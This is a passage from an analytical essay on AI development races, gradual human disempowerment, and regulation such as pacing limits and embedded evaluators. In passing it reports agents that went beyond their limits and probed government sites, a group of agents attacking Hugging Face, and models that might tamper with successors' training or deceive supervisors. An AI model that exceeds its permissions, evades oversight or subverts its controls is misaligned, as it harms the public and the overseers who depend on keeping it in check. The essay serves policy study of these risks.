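Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly estimated how much it lost by holding back. OpenAI said that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 reported in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). It continued to sell its existing models.

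The six-week delay may matter more than the staff. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are usually only a few months apart, according to another Chinese report, 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks if its rival kept going at full speed.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental 14-day wait at Anthropic. After the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable ones. This adds at most 8% to development time if a new generation of models takes six months, but could add up to 50% if AI systems speed up research so much that a generation takes four weeks. The wait is meant for the faster case, where it would slow development most, but a company would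 then also be under the most pressure to drop it.

It is less clear whether rivals followed. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that agreement might be difficult. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These were proposals for the industry, and neither Lotz nor 第一财经 reports a matching delay at OpenAI.

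The two companies slowed down at different times, and neither made its restraint conditional on the other's. So these cases cannot show whether joint pacing would hold, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model it holds only if each firm responds to what the other does.

The slowdowns are evidence against a crude version of premise 3, in which competition forces every developer to go as fast as possible, but they are weaker evidence against the premise itself. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks, and a company might slow down briefly even for selfish reasons, since another attack by its agents could drive customers away. Slowing down can also require little sacrifice, as it did for the leader that held back alone in Fudenberg and Koh's example. A harder test would be whether a company accepts a delay long enough for a careless rival to take the lead.

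OpenAI's pauses also came after its agents had gone beyond their limits. This supports the part of premise 3 about inadequate control, although both incidents happened during training or testing, not in products on sale. Neither incident shows that competition caused the failure.

### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety, and calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company that shows a responsible practice is workable can attract better staff and sometimes customers, which gives other companies a reason to copy the practice. Companies can also adopt safety techniques that a rival has published, and published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry.

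Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. When a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This is a chief executive's testimony about his own company's influence, and Amodei does not name the practices or say how often interest led to a change. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raises another problem in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Candidates may praise a practice to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

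The spread of safety policies is easier to check. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its first one, and that some companies introduced similar filters to block help with biological weapons. It also says the principles behind these policies informed laws in California and New York and rules in the European Union. The timing does not prove that Anthropic caused these changes, since the other developers faced the same risks and public concern.

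Anthropic says it could introduce its filters and related safeguards alone at a reasonable cost, but that the protections it might need for more capable models could be impossible without collective action. In its policy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a rival's much better safeguard if it could do so at comparable or lower cost, but not necessarily a delay. A race to the top may therefore work well for cheap safeguards but fail for the expensive ones that a developer in a close race is most tempted to skip.

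Amodei also admits that while a leading company has more influence over the others, its lead speeds up the whole field because rivals try to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, Anthropic might raise both the safety threshold and the speed at which firms approach it. Whether that reduces the danger depends on which rises faster.

Amodei also says that a company can push others to improve without being in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic could improve the industry from second place, the extra influence it gains from leading has to justify the extra speed. He thinks it does not, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei replies in effect that the industry would be more dangerous without Anthropic, and he points to occasions when the company gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Nobody can observe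 the industry that would have existed without Anthropic, so the record can't settle the question.

### Protection from investors

Investors may also pressure companies to move fast. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, after raising $81 billion in what Ortutay reports was the largest initial public offering on record. It announced its delay less than two weeks later.

Anthropic's share structure gives public shareholders almost no power to prevent such a decision. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Anthropic's seven co-founders own that share through a holding company, so they would keep its vote even after giving away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do. Their control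 ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

If Anthropic's next model were delayed by a year and its share price halved, angry shareholders could sell their shares, but even if they all voted together they could not elect a majority of the board or outvote the founders. Shareholders at an ordinary company could try to replace the directors.

The structure lets the trustees and founders choose restraint, but they could also choose to race, and public shareholders could not stop them in either case. The structure also does not protect the company from losing customers to a faster rival, or from needing to raise more money at a price that investors will accept. Stock market pressure cannot directly explain why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, because it did so nine months before it had any public shareholders.

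### What experts expect

Other specialists take the danger of racing seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025, including "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers, here over three rounds.

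Assuming governments and companies continued as usual, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 over the next five years, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating. They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 16.6% for competitive dynamics (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

"Catastrophic" has a lower threshold here than in the argument about human disempowerment. It means more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. A very expensive cyberattack would count, even if people kept full control of their societies.

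The experts also considered a scenario in which governments and companies take practical steps to reduce the risks. In that scenario, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but they put competitive dynamics between 5% and 10%. So they apparently thought that people could do a good deal to reduce the risk from racing. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures are averages of personal judgements, not measured frequencies. The experts also gave them before most of the events described here.

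### Governments and the war in Iran

Governments sometimes cite rivals to justify their decisions even more openly than companies do. In September 2026, after OpenAI's second pause, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that Trump's reason was that the country was leading China by a lot and would keep its lead. That same week he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. Trump's remark does not meet the test set out at the start, because he was declining to add a restraint, not removing one, but it does show a head of government treating a lead as a reason to keep going rather than as a chance to be careful.

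War puts a different kind of pressure on governments, because an army that takes longer to choose its targets may lose them. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds on average. Many teams can check targets at the same time, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each one.

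One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. The cause is disputed. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

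The role of Anthropic's Claude in the strike is also uncertain. Maven reportedly ran the model at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and that a human makes the final decision.

If the intelligence was out of date, people working without AI could have made the same mistake. If officers skipped a check because the system produced targets faster than they could review them, the strike would be an example of giving up a safeguard for speed. Even then, it would provide little evidence about AI agents that seek power, because nobody has suggested that Maven disobeyed its users. It would fit premise 4 better, since a person can formally make the final decision and still have too little time or information to reject what the software proposes.

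## How people could lose influence to AI that follows instructions

Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case for premises 4 and 5. Premise 4 is that competition leads organisations to hand decisions to AI, including obedient AI, and premise 5 is that the resulting loss of human power is large and hard to reverse. They begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well today.

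People influence institutions partly through explicit control, which is what they do on purpose to steer them, such as voting, going on strike, boycotting companies, taking officials to court and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control, because institutions cannot run without people. A café owner needs customers with money and staff who turn up, so she has to sell something people want and offer terms that workers accept, whether or not she cares about either group. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or a state without it.

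Explicit control also depends on implicit control. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and an election changes a government only if officials and police carry out the result. People could therefore keep all their current legal rights but achieve less by using them.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that institutions sometimes treat people badly, as when states have seized property or committed genocide. But because even the worst regimes needed people, their subjects kept some influence, and regimes that could not meet people's basic needs tended to fall.

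### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers' pay has made up about 60% of the country's output for over a century. People therefore do most of the work and most of the buying, and they pay for what they buy with their wages. If AI did the work more cheaply, people would no longer earn those wages.

Firms would have several reasons to replace workers with AI. Training a person takes years, but a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, and few such obligations apply to AI. Expecting automation can also speed it up. Students who think AI will soon do all translation have little reason to train as translators, which leaves firms with fewer good translators to hire and more reason to use AI.

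In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but steer less of the economy. Suppose people now spend 70 of every 100 units spent in the economy. If their spending doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, they would spend 140 of every 2,000, or 7%. Companies run by AI and trading with each other would do most of the buying, and so decide most of what gets built.

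In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies outbid people for basic resources, which leads to what Bales calls incapacitation. For example, if a household's income doubled but the price of electricity rose fourfold, the household could afford only half as much electricity as before.

### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators need people too, at least to run the police, and those people can refuse orders, as when a soldier declines to fire on a crowd. AI that follows instructions perfectly would obey such an order, so it could leave citizens less protected than AI that does not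 always follow instructions.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare a state funded by AI with countries that depend on oil revenue. Rulers who get their income from oil have little financial reason to invest in citizens, and Drago and Laine expect powerful people and organisations to lose that reason too once AI produces most of the wealth. Suppose a school place costs a government 100 and raises the pupil's lifetime tax payments by 150, a gain of 50. If AI does most of the work and schooling adds only 20 in tax, the government loses 80 on every pupil, and will fund the place only if it cares about children or voters insist.

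The evidence from oil is mixed. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* suggests that the political curse may exist only in certain periods, such as after the great price rise of the 1970s, or only in certain places. The United States and Canada drew heavily on natural resources while they industrialised, and both stayed democratic. Oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. A country's existing institutions therefore seem to matter a great deal, which is encouraging for established democracies.

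But none of these countries shows what happens when a state can do without its people's work. Americans and Canadians still worked and paid taxes, and even a state that gets almost all its revenue from oil needs human soldiers and officials. The comparison makes the intelligence curse plausible, but we can't use it to estimate how strong the curse would be.

Supporters of the argument also disagree about which form of dependence matters most. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz accepts the overall conclusion but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or not be there to do the work.

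### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and works of art as competing variants, some of which spread while others die out. A good recipe spreads because it helps the people who use it. A harmful ideology can spread too, but if it destroys the community that believes in it, few people are left to pass it on. This has limited how harmful a lasting culture could be. The limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of what people read and watched.

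Their example of a pattern that AI helps to spread is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems could reproduce it easily.

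AI also makes it cheap to test thousands of versions of a message and keep the one that holds people's attention longest. AI companions offer more patience and affection than most people can get from each other, so users have their own reasons to welcome them into their lives.

The argument is hardest to assess when it concerns culture, because culture shapes what people want. If an AI companion gradually changes someone's politics, and he is happy with his new opinions, it is unclear whether he has lost influence or changed his mind. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this makes culture harder to analyse than the economy.

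### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep each other in check, because influence between them can run in any direction. Governments can protect people from the market, but companies can also influence governments. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

Even a remedy that works can cause people to lose influence in another way. Suppose automation ends most people's wages, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a generous allowance. People can buy things again, but the government now depends on the companies for revenue, and citizens depend on the government for income. Citizens have lost economic influence over the state, which has gained economic influence over them. If the state also tries to protect people from manipulation by deciding which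 AI-made messages count as propaganda, it gains power over what they can learn about the allowance.

Whether these losses would reinforce each other depends on how well courts, elections and a free press still work at each step. Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible connections but do not estimate how strong they are.

### Why a firm would drop the human check

Premise 4 depends on organisations having a reason to hand over decisions even when doing so causes harm. Suppose a firm pays a person to check and approve each piece of AI work. Each check costs 10 and prevents errors that would cost the firm 4 and outsiders 8.

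| Cost per unit | With sign-off | Without sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| To the firm | 10 | 4 |
| To outsiders | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 12 |

Dropping the check saves the firm 10 and loses it 4, so the firm gains 6. Society as a whole saves the same 10 but loses 12, so it ends up 2 worse off. The AI has followed its instructions throughout, and the manager has done nothing unusual.

Price competition then pushes other firms to do the same. If the check costs 10 and all other costs come to 90, a firm without the check can sell at 94 and still make a profit, while a rival that keeps it must charge at least 100 to break even. The rival has to drop the check too, accept losses or persuade customers to pay more.

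Whether competition favours the check depends largely on who suffers from the errors. If the 8 falls on the firm's own customers and they know it, they will pay up to 8 more for checked work, which covers the extra 6. If it falls on strangers, or on customers who cannot tell checked work from unchecked, competition works against the check. A law that made the firm pay for all the damage would also give it a reason to keep the check, since dropping it would then cost the firm 12.

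Now suppose the AI improves and its errors do half as much damage, costing the firm 2 and outsiders 4. Dropping the check saves 10 and costs 6 in total, so it is worthwhile even counting the harm to outsiders, and the firm would still do it if it had to pay for all the damage. But once the check is gone, the person who used to decide no longer does. One such change hardly matters, but the same calculation could remove people from most of an economy's decisions, and the table does not count their loss of influence. Gradual disempowerment could therefore result from choices that are each sensible individually.

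Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking AI's work to become more expensive relative to automating it. In their model, more computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and it becomes rational for a firm to use unchecked AI while other people bear much of the risk. They note that people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

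Having AI check AI would be cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that systems with the same blind spots would give false confidence. They are hopeful that, as AI output becomes cheap, firms will compete on whether customers can trust it, and some will sell insurance on it. That would help most when the customer bears the harm.

### Selection without anyone's plan

The sign-off example involves one firm, but the AI researcher Andrew Critch looks at whole industries. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes processes that continue no matter who carries out each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant would arrive whoever was in front, and if one member stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he catches up.

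His main example is a fictional "production web" of automated companies. In one version software replaces managers before engineers, and in another it replaces engineers first. Either way, companies that automate make deals faster, the others fall behind, and the automated companies increasingly trade among themselves. Regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen their own rules or lose ground economically.

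Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects a system's course after a disturbance. If one board insists on human managers, its company shrinks and a more automated one takes its customers. Aligning or shutting down a single system would therefore not be enough. He also recommends reducing the pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate more.

In Critch's story, people eventually die because the companies use up resources such as farmland and drinking water. Obedient AI alone doesn't explain this ending, because if each system really served its shareholders, the profits would belong to people, who could spend them on farmland and clean water. One possible explanation is that boards order their AI managers to stop consulting them because consultation is slow, and the companies then drift away from what the owners want. Critch also says that the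 companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters tuned for productivity, so the story also involves some misalignment. He makes a stronger case that people would lose control than that they would go extinct.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a more general argument from evolution. Natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and traits that affect how widely a variant spreads. AI systems meet these conditions because companies build different ones, base new models on old ones, and copy those that sell.

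Hendrycks compares an agent with the rule "never break the law" to one whose rule is not to get caught. Suppose breaking a regulation earns a company 5 units of money, the fine is 100 and the authorities catch one offence in a hundred. The expected fine is 1, so the second agent gains 4 per offence on average, and other companies have a reason to copy it. Hendrycks also expects an agent to last longer if it is so involved in daily operations that its owner can't easily switch it off. He calls such behaviour "selfish", but he does not mean that the agent intends to be selfish.

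*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the comparison between AI and evolved organisms. It argues that organisms competing for resources evolve to look after themselves, whereas people select AI for its usefulness, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also notes that people will decide, at least at first, which systems get computing resources.

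This is a good reason to doubt that competition will make AI want to dominate people. It is a weaker reply to premise 4, because AI can be useful to its buyer and harmful to everyone else. For example, an agent that follows instructions and breaks regulations without getting caught is useful to its buyer.

Lo and Zhao (2026) find in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that selection can favour AI that helps people, but only under certain conditions. In their model, copies of an AI system share software and infrastructure, so one fault can affect them all. If people mainly restore the copies that have helped them, helping makes a copy more likely to survive such a fault.

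As a simplified example, suppose a fault strikes every other year. In a year without a fault, a copy that helps people leaves one successor, and a copy that works only on its own growth leaves three. After a fault, people restore every helpful copy and none of the others.

- If no copies help, the system dies out at the first fault.
- If all of them help, their number stays the same.
- If three-quarters help, the number grows by 12.5% every two years, which is faster than with any other mix.

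If half of the unhelpful copies can recover from a fault without people, only a quarter of all copies help in the fastest-growing mix, and if all of the unhelpful copies can, none help. Lo and Zhao find the same tendency in their full model. Above a certain level of self-repair, selection favours no help at all, even if people reward help perfectly.

People may also stop rewarding helpful systems. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave the checking to others. These results come from a model, and no one has observed them in real AI systems, but they support Kulveit and colleagues' view that people are safer when the surrounding systems need them.

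### How much people delegate now

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at under 1% in February. The company based its estimate on ratings by its own models. Delegation is less advanced outside the AI industry. Gallup found that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day.

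Neither figure measures lost influence. Someone who has AI tidy up her emails every day counts as a daily user but hasn't given up any important decisions. The survey could also miss a company that lets software set all its prices, because the job of setting prices would no longer exist and the remaining employees might not use AI.

The Anthropic figure comes closer to measuring a loss of influence, since leading work involves making choices about it. But Claude worked under human supervision, and the effect on people's influence depends on what the supervisors did. The share of work that Claude led would be 26% whether they rejected a fifth of its proposals and changed the direction of the research or approved everything after a glance.

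Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines more directly who makes the decisions, in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People with more expertise got Claude to do more work per instruction. Like the driver with the navigation app, these users delegated work without losing much control.

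The division may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The more often the AI makes the better choice, the more a company loses by letting people overrule it.

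Better evidence for premise 4 would show how often people overrule AI, what happens to their organisation when they do, and whether the organisation could still operate if the AI were unavailable for a month. Evidence that managers dropped a check on AI only after a rival did would show that competition was the cause.

### People will still own capital and vote

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes and answers, asks when humans were ever in control. He expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with "plenty of human ownership" and lasting checks and balances. On this view, people who no longer earn wages could live on the profits of AI companies and vote for governments that share those profits out.

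Mowshowitz agrees that no single group of humans was ever in charge. But human decisions, added together, still shaped what happened, and systems that failed people badly enough eventually broke down. He argues that competition would make ownership nominal, as with the corporate boards that could overrule their AI only at a ruinous cost. He also predicts that many AI systems will have no human owner, a more speculative claim that the argument does not depend on.

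Kulveit and colleagues cite an example from Millidge, in which England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning the old sources of wealth did not give them control of the new ones. The example shows that owners can lose power during rapid growth, but it does not show that humanity can, because the entrepreneurs were also people.

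Capital also protects only those who have it. A worker with no savings would depend entirely on the vote, and here the objection is stronger than Kulveit and colleagues allow. Pensioners no longer work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments are careful not to offend them, so governments evidently have reasons to listen to people besides needing their labour. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and who staff the police and the tax office. Nobody knows whether votes would carry the same weight if almost nobody worked.

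### Obedient AI could advise and represent people

If AI follows instructions, people can tell it to protect their influence. A citizen could have an AI adviser that reads every bill and an AI negotiator that never gets tired. 80,000 Hours gives the hope that advanced AI will help us deal with these problems as one reason not to worry much about them. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their proposals.

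Good advice does not remove the competitive pressure, though. In the sign-off example, an honest adviser would tell the manager that dropping the check harms outsiders and that keeping it will lose the firm customers. Every firm could receive this advice, understand the problem and still drop the check. To keep it, the firms would need an agreement or a law.

AI could make agreements easier to reach, because it could negotiate with thousands of parties at once and look for terms that suit them all. This seems the most promising form of the objection. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise very pessimistic, says that asking a well-aligned AI to solve gradual disempowerment "could work". He would not make this the main plan, because people may take steps they cannot undo before they ask the AI. The plan would also work only if those who benefit from the current course accepted the AI's answer.

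### Past automation raised living standards

Machines have replaced human work for more than two centuries, and people have become far richer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may differ from earlier machines, which did narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left other work for people to move into. A calculator does sums, for example, but a person still has to know which sums to do. AI could learn to work that out too, and to do whatever new jobs people moved into.

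This reply depends on its prediction that AI will do nearly everything better and more cheaply. If people keep an advantage in some kinds of work, or customers still prefer a human nurse or priest, wages and implicit control could survive. Rising wages in the next few years would not rule out a later collapse, because in the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

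The objection is also more about living standards than influence. The industrial revolution made workers richer while employers and armies still needed them, so we cannot infer from the history of automation what people would keep if employers and armies stopped needing them.

People who take the danger seriously disagree about how likely it is. Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome if nothing worse happens first. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a future in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might instead create abundance and unprecedented freedom.

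### What would make the loss hard to reverse

Organisations often reverse bad decisions, and a firm that regretted dropping its human check could hire people again. Premise 5 therefore needs reasons why a whole society could not do the same.

One way people could lose influence is by losing the skills they need to check AI's work. Catalini and colleagues point out that people become experts by doing routine work first. Suppose it takes ten years to train a senior engineer, and firms stopped hiring juniors eight years ago. They may still have enough senior engineers to check the AI's work today, but when those engineers retire, firms won't be able to replace them quickly, however much they pay. Some doctors became worse at detecting tumours after months of working with AI, which is an early and much milder example of this loss.

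People could also lose influence by becoming dependent on AI. In one version of Critch's story, some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but governments can't do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them to survive. A shutdown could fail even if no AI resisted it, because a government that cut off its own food supply would lose the support of its voters within days.

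A country that reduced its reliance on AI alone would also lose some growth and military strength while its rivals kept theirs, much as a single firm loses customers by restoring its human check. Citizens would have less power to make a reluctant government change course, since strikes would no longer stop production and automated police could break up protests.

Lo and Zhao's model adds a feedback loop that could speed up the decline. A shrinking human population can restore fewer AI systems after a fault, so selection favours AI that helps people less, and people decline further. But if AI cannot recover on its own, human decline also weakens AI, so it does less harm, and under the model's assumptions people never disappear entirely.

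People's loss of influence should be easier to reverse while AI still needs people for work such as repairing power stations and making chips, because they would still have the skills and leverage to take decisions back. But they might see little reason to do so, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, the first organisations to hand decisions to AI would mostly do well.

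## Rules for developers within one country

A rule that binds every developer can let companies exercise restraint without losing to less careful competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with a 60% chance of disaster, both teams would gain if the leader took every precaution, but the rival could not credibly promise to let the leader win. A law requiring both teams to take every precaution would make that promise unnecessary.

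This works only if the law covers both teams and somebody notices when one of them breaks it. In the same example, where winning safely is worth 1, a rival that broke the law while the leader obeyed could expect a payoff of almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. If inspectors catch half of such breaches and block the release, the rival still does better on average by breaking the law, because getting caught leaves it no worse off than obeying. Adding a fine of at least 0.3 removes that advantage. If inspectors catch only one breach in ten, the fine has to be at least 2.7, which is more than winning safely is worth and might be more than a company could pay.

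### Amodei's plan and his five principles

The companies that such rules would bind have written some of the main proposals for them in the United States. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) offered a blueprint for a federal framework in June. In September, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
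2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei had become worried about the Hugging Face attack and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

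In November, Amodei outlined a US law based on five principles, one of which is a duty to assess risks. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported because they promote transparency, meaning that developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Companies assess their own risks, and researchers and the public can examine what the companies disclose. A duty to assess risks addresses the temptation to skip tests that could reveal a danger and delay a product.

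Testing and auditing rules have outsiders check a developer's models. Amodei compares AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He wants the authorities to block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards. A developer would then gain nothing by skipping safety work to finish first, because its model could not go on sale.

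But tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Amodei's third principle therefore calls for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. They would check that the company keeps its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. They could also reveal the hidden progress that makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

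The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer with a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Like Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, this would slow development most if AI greatly sped up research. A generation of models that would otherwise take four weeks to build would take three to four times as long. The limit therefore does the most to weaken the incentive to use each lead to gain a bigger one, which grows as AI improves.

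The rule's effectiveness would depend heavily on how the law defined "much stronger". If each model were compared only with the one before it, a company could avoid the wait by making ten small improvements in a row. Comparing each model with the last one that had gone through the wait would close this loophole.

Amodei's last principle is pacing, which includes government power to block risky training. Even if every model passed its tests, developers could build new models faster than anyone learned to control them. Only a limit on all developers would remove the pressure to keep up. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment, so they would probably check both this limit and the wait.

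The US government has already shown it can take a model off the market. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, which forced their removal from public access. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners. A law on pacing could instead state what evidence of danger justifies a block and how a company can appeal.

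### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluation is the only one of the five principles that both leading developers have begun to try with outsiders. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive information, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

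A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with two of the arrangements at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
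|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Like an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope, but covers training, evaluation and internal use | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Main question | How risky Anthropic's models and practices are | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
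| Limits on publication | Redactions | Redactions and requested delays | Redactions, and no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment for the work and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work.

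In September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI's pilot does not meet this pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's offer.

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most for loss of control, because some of the worst risks may arise before release. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its supervisors, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings, but not the public. Any action would then depend on that committee, which is part of OpenAI's own structure.

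METR's work at Anthropic is an example of what deep access can produce. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR would have had little reason to publish this if its only role were to reassure the public.

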